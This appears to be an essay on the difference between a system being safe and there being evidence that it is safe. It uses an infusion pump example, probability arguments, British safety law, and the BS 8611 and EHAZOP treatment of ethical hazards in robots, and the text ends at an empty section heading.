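# Ensurance and assurance: whether a system can be safe without evidence of safety, and why ethical hazards complicate the answer

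## Safety, evidence of safety, and the four ways they combine

Safety engineering deals with systems that can hurt people when they go wrong, such as aircraft, reactors, medical devices and, more recently, robots and software built on artificial intelligence. Engineers make these systems safe, and they give other people good grounds to believe that the systems are safe. The first task can be called *ensurance*. *Assurance* is the usual name for both the grounds and the work of producing them. Ensurance and assurance are easy to confuse because the same team often does both at once, with much of the same paperwork.

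A system can be safe without evidence that it is safe. Suppose a hospital owns two infusion pumps, which push a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. The pumps have identical hardware and software. One has a full file: the design analysis, the list of things that could go wrong, the test reports, and the factory inspection sheet. The other once had the same file, but a previous owner lost it, and the manufacturer has since closed. The two pumps fail equally rarely, but the documented one is the only one that the hospital can show is safe.

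The story only works if the hospital does not know that the pumps are identical, because otherwise the surviving file would be evidence for both. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, a paper from NASA and the University of Glasgow, Holloway and Johnson consider when engineers may trust a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. They say engineers can have very high confidence when the components, architecture, requirements and operating environment are all the same, when they understand the behaviour of the parts well, and when tests on the old system matched its later performance. Similarity is therefore a kind of evidence, and somebody has to establish it. The undocumented pump is physically identical to the documented one, but the hospital knows nothing that connects the two.

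### The terms

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated use and setting. This is weaker than the everyday sense of "safe", which is often that nothing bad will happen. The encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* calls that absolute safety, an ideal that engineers can approach but never reach. They can reach relative safety, where harm is unlikely but still possible. As Holloway and Johnson point out, nobody can truly call a system free from accidents for ever until it has gone out of service, and what counts as acceptable differs between industries, cultures and individuals. Both pumps are safe in the relative sense on an ordinary ward, with the drugs they were built for, but they are not necessarily safe next to an MRI scanner.

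A hazard is a condition or source of possible harm, such as air in the tube or a motor that runs too fast. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the common formula for risk, which multiplies the severity of a harm by its frequency. If the severity is fixed (a patient dies, say), engineers can limit the risk only by putting an upper bound on the frequency. This is why their definition of an "assured" system includes a number. There must be good reasons to believe that the system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, for instance no more than once in a million demands.

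For Bloomfield and Rushby, assurance is the process of justifying such a claim, so that it is rational to believe it and later experience will very probably confirm it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, uses the word for the product of that process, "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk. Both uses are common, and mixing them does little harm. The framework also ties assurance to an audience, the "relevant stakeholders" who must have the confidence. An engineer who once tested the undocumented pump and remembers the results has grounds for trusting it that the hospital lacks. Safety, at least on the simplest view, does not depend on an audience, because the pump overdoses patients at the same rate whatever anyone knows about it.

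### A case for the pump

Engineers usually set out their grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety they call it a safety case. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) describes the usual shape as a tree, with a safety claim at the top, layers of argument below it, and test reports or analysis results at the bottom. For the documented pump, a much shortened case might run:

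- Claim: on an adult ward, with approved drugs, the pump gives a dangerous overdose no more than once in a million infusions.
- Argument: the designers have found every credible cause of an overdose; the pump's controls stop those causes reliably enough to keep within the bound; and the pump on the ward matches the design that the engineers analysed.
- Evidence: the hazard analysis (for the list of causes), the design analysis and test reports (for the controls), and the factory inspection sheet (for the match).

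Evidence needs an argument to connect it to safety, but the argument is easy to overlook because the evidence looks as if it could stand alone. A test report may record that the motor stopped when a sensor reading crossed a limit, but somebody still has to explain what this shows about whether overdoses happen, and how often. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for this step, from a claim about "something measured" (the team ran these tests to this standard) to a claim about "something useful" (so faults of this type are absent).

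Anyone could write the same claim and argument for the undocumented pump, which lacks the evidence, and the reasoning would be no worse. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for people who work on safety-critical systems, calls such an argument "valid but unsupported" and says the case as a whole is not yet sound. It also tells authors to report any deficiencies, "whether in known performance or in the evidence of performance". The undocumented pump is deficient only in evidence. The old engineer's memories would not fix this, because the guidance calls for evidence that other people can verify and audit.

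The hospital could run the undocumented pump for a while and count the failures, but this would support only a modest claim about how rarely it fails. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50–50. Commercial aviation needs a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Even testing a thousand copies at once would take more than a century.

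Records of how a system was designed and built can justify more confidence from the same test results. Suppose engineers have examined these records and are 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that prior confidence with the test results, and *n* trouble-free hours then make another 10*n* likely. If the two pumps each run for 10,000 hours without failure, and the records support that prior confidence, the documented pump is likely to run for about another 100,000 hours without failure, while the undocumented one has even odds of another 10,000. The hospital can draw different conclusions about pumps that behaved identically because only one has records.

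### The distinction in the literature, and the word for it

Safety engineers already make this distinction, though they seldom use a pair of nouns for it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that discussions of assured systems have "two interrelated threads": how to build dependable systems, and how to justify confidence that they are dependable. Holloway and Johnson say that any system on which lives depend should be safe, and that its designers, operators and regulators should know that it is. They then restate this in terms of confidence instead of knowledge, saying that the system should be acceptably free from accidents and losses, and that those people should have the required level of confidence that it is.

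Bloomfield and Rushby also apply the distinction to current work on AI. They welcome the many efforts to make AI systems more reliable and grant that much of this work has succeeded, but say that it "does not amount to assurance", because assurance needs a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. A developer who halves a model's error rate has improved ensurance, but perhaps not assurance if they still can't say what the rate is on the cases that matter.

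People also make the opposite mistake of treating good working practices as proof of a good product. *Approaches to Safety Assurance* (2015), a set of slides, gives the example of baking a cake. Following the recipe does not guarantee a perfect cake, and although having a master chef raises confidence, someone still has to look at the cake. The slides add that the qualities engineers build into a system to support safety "do not ensure it", and that being able to assure safety is different from actually assuring it. For example, a pump designed for easy testing still has to be tested.

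"Assurance" often means both making a system safe and showing that it is safe. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* describes an "AI assurance process" that includes managing risk and ensuring effectiveness, which is work on the system itself as well as on the grounds for trusting it. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, argues that reviewers of AI systems need to know not only whether "the system is safe" but also which claim someone is making, within which system boundary, against which class of risk and on what evidence.

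A separate word for making a system safe would help, but "ensurance" is rare, and no safety standard or textbook appears to define it. Merriam-Webster marks *ensurance* as obsolete and defines it as the act or means of ensuring, specifically insurance. It derives the word from Anglo-French, probably as an alteration of the French *assurance*, so the two nouns may well have begun as one. The verbs once overlapped too. The Oxford English Dictionary's entry for *ensure* quotes a translation of 1483, "I ensure you that it is trouthe", where a modern writer would use "assure". Outside engineering, "ensurance" has also been used to mean bringing something about. Wordnik quotes a passage whose narrator wanted command over his followers "for the ensurance of discipline". The nearest equivalent in the safety literature is a pair of verbs in the conclusion of the first version of Bloomfield and Rushby's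 report, which refers to methods "to ensure and assure critical properties" of AI systems.

### Four combinations

If safety and assurance are separate properties, a system can have both, either or neither.

| | Assured | Unassured |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The documented pump; a certified airliner with a long record of safe flight | The undocumented pump |
| **Unsafe** | The Boeing 737 MAX before regulators grounded it in 2019 | The Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 |

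The table is a simplification, since both properties come in degrees. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a speculative scale in which weak assurance might support a failure rate of one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million and strong assurance one in a billion. A pump can therefore be assured for one claim and unassured for a stricter one, so we can place it in the table only after specifying the claim. "Unassured" also covers both systems that nobody has examined and systems that somebody has examined and found dangerous.

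Few people dispute the cells where safety and assurance agree. Airliners are the standard success, since engineers assure them, regulators certify them, and their safety record supports that judgement. The Uber car that struck a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona clearly failed on both counts. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to "other" and back, then as bicycle, unknown, and bicycle again, so the car never determined where she was heading. They add that developers had since moved to better ways of combining sensor data, but that nobody knew, as of 2024, how to provide assurance for them. Later cars may have become safer while staying in the right-hand column.

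The 737 MAX is harder to place. It was certified, but two of the aircraft crashed after MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby count these crashes among accidents that arise at least partly from interactions nobody anticipated, often because engineers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. The 737 MAX could be described as assured but unsafe, or as never assured, because the confidence in it was not justified. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the MCAS affair as a sign of how vulnerable certification is to capture by the industry it oversees. False assurance is confidence that a system does not merit. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a badly flawed safety case.

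The right reading depends on how strictly we define "justified". Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, requires the argument to be indefeasible. Bloomfield (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, explains that this means engineers must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. A case that overlooked a hazard which a competent critic would have raised fails this test, so the systems behind most notorious disasters don't count as assured. Some still do, because the criterion covers only credible doubts, and events sometimes occur that nobody had reason to expect. Also, if the 95 per cent confidence from the arithmetic above is well calibrated, about five in every hundred systems assured to that level contain faults, and some of those faults will be dangerous. Holloway and Johnson set aside the philosophical question of whether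 one can "know" a falsehood, and observe that what people say they know about safety sometimes turns out to be false. That seems sensible. Some systems are therefore assured but unsafe, though fewer than a list of certified failures would suggest.

The undocumented pump is more disputed. Calling it safe assumes that safety depends only on its failure rate. *Safe Design*, an article in the philosophy of technology, argues that engineers cannot define safe design as minimising numerical risk, because they also face uncertainty, where they do not know the probabilities. The undocumented pump has a low risk, but the people who must decide whether to use it are deeply uncertain about it. In a real hospital, missing records might also mean that nobody did the tests, a possibility the example rules out by stipulation. Ethical hazards are potential sources of psychological, social or environmental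 harm, such as deception or bias. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) holds that perceiving such a hazard can harm a user even if the hazard never occurs.

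## Whether safety is a fact about the system or also about what is known

Two people can agree on how often the undocumented pump will overdose a patient and still disagree about whether it is safe. On what can be called the realist view, the failure rate determines whether the pump is safe. Safety is a fact about a system in a stated use and setting, and evidence only helps people discover it. On the epistemic view, safety also depends on how much people know about the system, so a pump that nobody understands is less safe than an identical one that somebody has studied. If the epistemic view is right, ensurance and assurance can never be completely separated, because learning about a system is part of making it safe.

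### The realist view

The plainest argument for realism is that the causes of an accident are facts about the system or its surroundings. A pump overdoses a patient because a sensor sticks, or because the software meets an input that its programmers did not foresee. The file in the hospital's office plays no part in this. Rushby writes that a computer system can fail only if it has a fault, and that whether a faulty system then fails depends on whether the circumstances in which it runs trigger the fault. Losing the file could still matter indirectly, if nurses without a manual set the pump wrongly, but a realist would count that change in use among the causes too.

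Steigleder's definition of risk in *Risk and Rights* fits this view. A risk is a "real or realistic possibility" of harm, even if nobody knows its probability. A skater on thin ice is at risk whether or not anyone has measured the ice.

Realism also fits the way people talk about discoveries. Suppose the hospital finds the lost file, and it shows that the tests went well. People would naturally say that the pump had been safe all along. If safety required proof, the pump would have become safe only when the hospital found the file. People talk about discoveries of danger in the same way. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX because of new information about a danger that was already in the design when they certified it.

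False assurance is harder still to describe without realism. Calling a safety case false means comparing what people believed about a system with what the system was like. If "safe" meant "shown to be safe", there would be nothing to compare. The complaint about the Nimrod was that the aircraft was dangerous, and this definition cannot account for that complaint. Under it, the aircraft was safe if its safety case counted as showing that it was, and otherwise the only complaint would be about unfinished paperwork.

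Even engineers who think their field is mostly about knowledge distinguish between a system being safe and our knowing that it is. Holloway and Johnson hold that software system safety is "primarily concerned with epistemic questions". In *Towards a Comprehensive Consideration of Epistemic Questions in Software System Safety*, they say the most important question about software on which lives depend is "How do we know the system is safe?" That question would be trivial if being safe consisted in our knowing it.

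This shows that safety is not the same thing as proof of safety. Hardly anyone claims that it is, and philosophers defend a more modest epistemic view.

### The epistemic view

Möller, Hansson and Peterson argue in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that safety depends on the severity of a harm, its probability, and the uncertainty about both. They object to the assumption that safety is just the opposite of risk, so that a system becomes safer exactly as its risk falls. Risk is usually calculated as severity times probability (the "expected harm"), so two systems can have equal risk even though the estimate for one rests on decades of records and the estimate for the other on a guess. On their view, the two systems are not equally safe, because the guess is more uncertain.

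The idea that safety depends partly on what is known has intuitive appeal. Suppose a salesman tells a hospital that, as far as he remembers, his model of pump overdoses about one patient in two million. A laboratory has thoroughly tested a rival model and estimates its rate at one in a million. Many buyers would call the tested pump the safer choice, although its estimated rate is twice as high.

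Möller, Hansson and Peterson also draw two distinctions. The one between absolute and relative safety concerns how much risk may remain. The one between objective and subjective safety concerns what makes a statement about safety true. Objective safety depends on how things are, while subjective safety depends on what a particular person believes. The distinctions are independent, so a realist can hold that safety is both relative and objective. On that view, whether the pump is below the limit does not depend on what anyone believes.

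Ordinary usage supports the relative sense. Boholm, Möller and Hansson studied how people use "risk", "safe" and "secure" in everyday language (abstract reprinted in barfblog's *The trouble with meanings of risk, safety and security*, 2015). They found that people often use "safe" and "secure" to compare things, which is evidence against reading "safe" as all or nothing. They also found that everyday speakers rarely mean anything numerical by "risk", whereas most specialist definitions are quantitative. Neither finding shows whether safety is objective or subjective, since people also compare objective properties, such as height.

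Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that, strictly speaking, an objective concept of safety "is not attainable". In any system that involves both people and technology, every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and every estimate is uncertain because the people making it lack some of the relevant knowledge. A concept of safety that leaves out this lack of knowledge is therefore inadequate. Möller proposes an *intersubjective* concept instead, which ties safety to the best judgement that a community of informed people can reach rather than to one person's opinion.

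The argument is weakest where it moves from evaluations of safety to safety itself. Every reading of a patient's temperature is also an estimate, and some thermometers are poor, but the temperature does not therefore depend partly on what the nurses know. "Not attainable" could mean that nobody can ever be certain how safe a system is, which a realist can accept. It could also mean that there is no fact to be certain about, but the argument from estimates does not show that. Möller recommends the intersubjective concept because it comes "as close as possible to the ideal of an objective concept". If there is an ideal for our judgements to approach, most of the realist's position still stands.

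Discussions of whether risk is a "social construction" often involve a similar confusion between risk and descriptions of it. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, but adds that risk is "not an objective truth to be discovered and calculated", because it is affected by uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as where a system's training data came from or how people will actually use the system. A speaker on a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) is more careful, saying that it is uncontroversial to call risk a social construction if "risk" means the results of a risk assessment. An analyst who puts the chance of a fatal accident below 1 per cent, and says that the supporting knowledge is strong, is making a judgement. Calling risk a social construction in this sense leaves open whether there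 is an objective risk that such judgements could describe correctly.

The intersubjective version can handle some cases of false assurance. The knowledge behind the Nimrod's safety case was poor, however confident its readers felt, so a defender of the epistemic view can say that the aircraft was less safe than people believed at the time. Faults that nobody could have been expected to foresee are harder for the view to handle. Suppose a competent community examines a pump carefully, justifiably concludes that it is safe, and discovers a lethal fault of this kind two years later. On the intersubjective view, the pump was safe until the discovery, which would sound strange to the families of earlier victims. A realist can tell them that the pump was unsafe all along and that the engineers' conclusion was justified but false.

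### Hazards that nobody can put a number on

Engineering practice supports the epistemic view better than the argument from estimates does. According to Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), several important principles of safety engineering do not fully make sense if safety means only reducing risk, because they also reduce uncertainty. Hansson examines two of these principles in *Safe Design*.

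An engineer who uses a safety factor of 2 for a bridge designs it to carry twice the greatest load that it will meet in practice. The margin is needed partly because loads vary and some batches of steel are weaker than others. Engineers can often describe such variation with probabilities, but test data on a material may fit two statistical distributions equally well in the middle of the range, while the two disagree widely about the rare, very weak samples that cause collapses. Safety factors also guard against an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, ways of failing that nobody knows about, and mistakes by the designers. Hansson finds it difficult to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

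The other principle is to use several independent barriers. Swedish plans for nuclear waste put it in a copper canister, surround the canister with bentonite clay, and bury both deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. By the usual standards of probabilistic risk analysis, which calculates the chance of each accident and adds up the expected harm, it would be unnecessary to have all of these barriers. Engineers include them in case the canister fails for a reason the calculation omits.

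Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that the chance of its sinking is incredibly low and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Those figures imply that the ship should not have lifeboats. Hansson thinks a good engineer would keep them, because the calculation may be wrong and an error could lead to disaster. People's reactions to a new design add further uncertainty, because they have no meaningful probability in advance. For example, some drivers who got better brakes drove faster or braked later.

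These examples are persuasive, but a realist can accept them, because they show only that safety is different from *calculated* risk, not that it is different from real risk. Lifeboats are equipment, and if the ship sinks they save the same number of people whatever anyone believed beforehand. Extra steel likewise holds up the bridge in a storm that no engineer imagined. Safety factors and barriers are ensurance against the engineers' own ignorance. The lost file is different, since finding it would not change the pump.

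Hansson calls the reduction of uncertainty, strictly interpreted, "an epistemic goal rather than a practical one". He values it because it leads to better-informed decisions, and because choosing the less uncertain option keeps the risk within stricter bounds. On this account, knowledge matters because it helps people avoid harm, which is roughly what a realist would say.

A better reply for the epistemic side is that a realist who appeals to "real risk" must explain what that risk is, particularly for a new design that has never failed because it has never run. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson observes that every use of the word "risk" combines knowledge and uncertainty, and that where there is a risk, something must be unknown. Someone who knew everything about the ward, down to each keystroke, would know which patients the pump was going to overdose, so for that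 person no probabilities would remain.

### Two meanings of probability

Both sides can accept that risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. They differ over what the probability is.

The probability of an overdose can be a physical tendency of the system, meaning the proportion of all the infusions it might perform in a stated setting that would end in an overdose. Even software that always gives the same output for the same input has a failure rate, because its inputs on the ward vary and some of them trigger the fault. The rate depends on the mix of inputs, which is another reason to state the use and setting before calling anything safe. On this reading the two pumps have the same probability of an overdose, so they are equally safe.

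Probability can also mean the degree of belief that the evidence justifies. On this reading, a one-in-a-million probability of an overdose describes how strongly someone with particular information should expect one. The hospital has more information about the documented pump, so it can justifiably assign that pump a lower probability of an overdose, and in this sense the documented pump is safer.

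Calculations in safety engineering often use both meanings at once. Rushby gives the probability that a system fails when called upon as

*P*(failure) = *P*(failure if faulty) × (1 − *P*(no faults))

The first factor can be a physical tendency, which engineers estimate by testing. The second cannot be, at least for a single system, because that system either has a fault or has none. Rushby treats the probability of there being no faults as a measure of confidence. He illustrates the trade-off between the factors with the computer systems that protect nuclear reactors. Early regulators seemed to assume that such a system was faulty, and required enough testing to show that it failed less than once in a thousand demands. If they had accepted that modest assurance justifies 90 per cent confidence in faultlessness, tests showing fewer than one failure in a hundred demands would have given the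 same overall figure, since a one-in-ten chance of a fault times a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure is one in a thousand. Testing for one in a hundred is much cheaper. Two reactors could therefore have the same official failure probability, one because of long testing and the other partly because of good records.

Rushby also mentions a way to avoid talking about belief. We can treat a system as a random draw from all the systems that developers might build to the same requirements by the same methods. A 90 per cent probability of faultlessness then means that nine in ten such systems have no faults. This is a kind of physical fact, but about a population rather than a single system. If regulators approve ten types of aircraft on this basis, they should expect one type to have faults, and passengers cannot learn from the figure whether they are on that type.

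Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how far the two meanings can diverge. Suppose a safety case claims that an aircraft has a catastrophic failure on no more than one flight in a billion, and assessors are 99 per cent confident in the claim. If the claim is wrong, they are sure that the rate is still no worse than one in a thousand. The probability of a catastrophe on the next flight is then, at worst,

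0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is one in a hundred thousand, about ten thousand times worse than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Bishop and colleagues write that the real, physical probability is still "a specific number between 0 and 1", but an unknown one. Their formula gives the highest probability that assessors need to assign to an accident on the next flight, given what they know.

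The same formula works for the pumps. Suppose both in fact meet the claim of no more than one overdose in a million infusions, and that a pump which did not meet it would overdose no more than one patient in a thousand. With the file, the hospital might be 99 per cent confident in the claim; without it, 50 per cent. These confidence figures are invented, but they show the size of the effect:

| | Documented pump | Undocumented pump |
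|---|---|---|
| Physical overdose rate | At most 1 in 1,000,000 | At most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Highest probability the hospital need assign to an overdose at the next infusion | About 1 in 91,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |

If the hospital ran the undocumented pump for a million infusions, it should expect at most one overdose, not five hundred. A realist will therefore say that the bottom row describes the hospital and not the pump. The epistemic reply is that the hospital has to decide before the million infusions take place, without access to the top row. Both are correct. There is also a problem with using the bottom row alone to measure safety. If the manufacturer made the documented pump ten times more reliable and the hospital's confidence stayed at 99 per cent, patients would be much better protected against overdoses, but the figure would improve only from about 1 in 91,000 to about 1 in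 99,000.

The epistemic camp is also divided over whether a single probability can always express doubt. These calculations include doubt in one probability, and a strict Bayesian, who holds that a rational person can always do this, would consider that enough. On that view, safety can be the opposite of risk after all, as long as the risk includes the doubt. Hansson's distinction between risk and uncertainty, however, allows for cases where no single number is justified. The 50 per cent in the example is one, because nobody at the hospital could say why it should not be 20 or 80. The assumed worst case is no better justified. Bishop and colleagues allow that an assessor might not trust any upper limit below 1, where 1 means certain failure. With a limit of 1, the documented pump's figure rises to about 1 in 100 and the undocumented pump's to about 1 in 2. Because an arbitrary choice can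 change the results this much, there is reason to report the uncertainty separately, as Möller, Hansson and Peterson want.

### What the law does when proof is missing

Courts have to decide who loses when proof is missing. Elliott and Appleby's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* places the question of how safe is "safe enough" at the centre of British health and safety law. The main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, backs its duties with criminal penalties. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their employment, such as hospital patients, to risks to their health or safety.

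Engineers know this standard as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), English courts have applied it by weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The duty is therefore relative in the sense above, because the employer need not remove every risk.

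Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, when a prosecutor alleges that someone failed to do what was reasonably practicable, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This reverses the usual rule that the prosecution must prove every part of its case. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to put the burden back on the prosecution. Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) records that the minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, what they could practicably do to protect others. A careful employer who is charged should therefore be able to explain that thinking.

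The prosecution must still prove that there was a risk, though, and the courts have had to say what counts as one. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings, but nobody had caught the disease. The museum's lawyers argued for a narrower reading of "risks". XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that the Court of Appeal held that "risk" conveys the possibility of danger, and that requiring "actual danger" would make a central part of the Act ineffective. The court upheld the conviction without requiring the prosecution to show that the bacteria had harmed anyone.

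A later case, *Regina v Porter* (2008), shows that "possibility" does not cover every danger that nobody has ruled out. If it did, every undocumented machine would be a risk in law, and the Court of Appeal would have adopted something close to the epistemic view. The case concerned a headteacher and a child who had jumped from a flight of steps in a school playground. The judges noted that the playground had many other places from which a child might jump, and that none of them had caused trouble. An expert witness thought the steps were well built and saw no foreseeable danger in them. The court quashed the conviction. According to Estates Gazette's summary of the ruling, the prosecution had to prove a real risk "as opposed to a fanciful or hypothetical risk".

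So the law treats missing evidence differently depending on what has to be proved. The accused goes free if nobody can show that a real risk existed, but loses if the prosecution shows one and nobody can show whether the accused could reasonably have done more. The lost file could therefore decide the hospital's case. Infusion pumps are a familiar source of overdoses, so the prosecution could probably establish a real risk without much difficulty. The hospital would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and a prosecutor would ask why it had not tested the pump or used the other one. With the file, the hospital might well have a defence, even though the pumps are identical.

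Section 40 is a rule about trials, and it does not equate unproved safety with a lack of safety. The accused has to prove that no more was reasonably practicable, but whether that is true does not depend on the proof. An employer who took every reasonable precaution and cannot prove it may be convicted despite having done what the duty required. *Porter* is realist in the same way, since the test is whether the steps were really dangerous. Knowledge still matters, because testing a machine is itself something an employer can do about a risk, often cheaply, and so the duty to reduce risk can include a duty to find out. An employer who neglects to do so may have broken the law even if the machine later turns out to be safe.

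### "Safe" and "acceptably safe"

Giving each side its own word resolves some of the dispute. "Safe" could describe a system whose real risk is low enough, and "acceptably safe" a system that people have good enough grounds to rely on. The undocumented pump would then be safe, but not acceptably safe until somebody tested it. Similarly, Habli defines safety without mentioning knowledge and treats confidence separately, as something people communicate along with a claim of safety. This is enough for most engineering decisions, because realists and their opponents would both keep the pump off the ward and want it tested.

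However, "acceptable" is a poor word for this because it already has other meanings. People accept risks in exchange for benefits, and a doctor may reasonably offer a dying patient an experimental treatment that nobody would call safe. People also accept risks they have chosen more readily than risks imposed on them, and Habli asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and "given what else". "Safe to rely on" would be clearer, because a term that covers evidence, benefit and consent together will hide disagreements about each of them.

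New terms also don't change the definition of safety. If safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, someone still has to decide whether "unacceptable" applies to the actual risk or to the risk as far as anyone can tell. The realist answer, that it applies to the actual risk, is better for most purposes. It lets people say that engineers were justified but mistaken, and recognize safety improvements that nobody has yet measured. The drawback is that people can only estimate how safe a system is, and for a wholly new kind of system they may not be able to make a useful estimate.

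The disagreement is also moral, so changing the terminology would not remove it. Suppose the hospital connects a patient to the undocumented pump without testing it, and the infusion goes perfectly. Everyone can agree that the hospital behaved recklessly. A realist will add that the patient was as safe as the patient in the next bed, so the fault lies wholly in how the hospital made its decision. On the epistemic view, the patient also lost out, because nobody could have given them good grounds for trusting the pump. For overdoses, the difference hardly matters in practice, since the remedy is the same. It matters more for harms that consist partly in people's relationship to a system, such as being unable to tell whether it is deceiving them.

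## Why ethical hazards are said to resist the separation

The undocumented pump doses its patients correctly whether or not anyone can prove it. Several writers on robots and AI doubt that the same holds for deception, unfair treatment and loss of dignity. They worry that a robot that seems biased may harm people even if it isn't. Much of this discussion uses the terms of a British standard for robots.

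### What BS 8611 counts as ethical harm

BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually known by its number, BS 8611, is a guide to the ethical design of robots. BSI, the British standards body, published it in April 2016 and withdrew it in March 2023, when a revised edition took its place. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The 2016 edition defines three terms:

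- An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being".
- An ethical hazard is "a potential source of ethical harm".
- An ethical risk is how probable it is that ethical harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard.

The definitions follow the pattern of safety engineering, except in what counts as harm. Engineers normally call the damage itself the harm, such as the overdose, but BS 8611 calls something a harm if it is *likely* to compromise well-being. On a literal reading, a robot could therefore do ethical harm to someone whose well-being never suffers. The drafters may have worded this loosely, so it would be unwise to rely much on that reading. Their examples of ethical harm are mostly things that people actually undergo: stress, embarrassment, anxiety, addiction, discomfort, deception, humiliation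 and being disregarded. These examples relate to belief in different ways, since people have to feel embarrassment to be embarrassed, but deception works only while the victim doesn't notice it.

The standard lists twenty ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of trust, invasion of privacy, addiction to a robot, loss of employment and anthropomorphisation (treating a machine as if it were human). For each hazard, the standard gives the associated risk and ways to reduce it and check that the reduction worked. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), a summary of the revised edition, says the revision updated this table, the ethical guidelines, and the advice on verification and validation. The summary mentions no change to the definitions, so the 2016 wording probably still stands. The summary also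 says that ethical hazards are broader than physical ones and that physical hazards imply ethical hazards. A pump that overdoses patients is therefore an ethical hazard too.

Much of the approach comes from safety engineering. A trade-press guide, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reports that designers should make ethical risks as low as reasonably practicable, the ALARP standard of British safety law. As a general principle, a robot should also pose no more ethical risk than a human doing the same job. But BS 8611 is only guidance, and a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) says that no law requires anyone to show that they have dealt adequately with ethical hazards. This is too broad, since discrimination and privacy have their own laws, but there is no general duty to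 reduce ethical risk comparable to the safety duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act.

It is also hard to say when an ethical risk is low enough. Winfield and Winkle point out that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as trusting a robot too much, and that the psychological risks may differ between cultures. The trade guide adds that designers may struggle to obtain a precise ethical specification for a robot. The pump's overdose rate on a given ward doesn't depend on which patient is asked, but according to the guide, validating a robot's ethics could give different results with different users.

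### EHAZOP, and hazards that depend on expectations

Engineers have a well-established method, HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), for finding physical hazards. A team takes one part of a process and one "guide word", such as MORE or LATE, and asks what would happen if, say, more fluid flowed through a pipe than the designers intended. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, adapt this to ethics. Their method, EHAZOP, compares what a robot does with what its user expects, instead of with what its designers intended. It runs as follows:

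1. The team reads a plain description of the robot. A companion method, CHAZOP ("creative HAZOP"), helps developers to write descriptions that people without a technical background can follow.
2. The team picks something about the robot: a function, its physical design, or how much autonomy it has in performing a function.
3. The team applies a guide word. The eight words are MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, DIFFERENT, IN ADDITION and NEVER, and each describes a way in which the robot might depart from the user's expectations.
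4. The combination gives a "what if?" question, such as "What if the robot did this with LESS AUTONOMY than the user expects?"
5. The team discusses whether ethical harm could follow, records any hazard, and moves on to the next combination. Some combinations lead nowhere.

Suppose a robot reminds an elderly man to take his tablets at nine o'clock, but he expects the reminder at eight. The word LATE would prompt the team to ask whether he might spend an hour worrying or stop trusting the robot. If the robot also tells his daughter, without his knowledge, when he misses a dose, the words IN ADDITION would lead the team to a privacy hazard.

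The first of these hazards disappears if someone tells the man that the reminder comes at nine, even though the robot stays the same. A developer can therefore create or remove some ethical hazards just by changing what users believe, which seems impossible with the hazard of a pump that runs too fast.

Physical safety can also depend on what people expect, so its contrast with ethical hazards is smaller than it looks. A nurse who wrongly expects a pump to stop at the end of a dose may cause an overdose, and training could prevent this without any change to the pump. EHAZOP shows that some ethical hazards depend on what people believe, but assurance concerns what they have good grounds to believe. The man who guesses that the reminder will come at nine is as well protected against the LATE hazard as one who has read the manual.

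### The workshops

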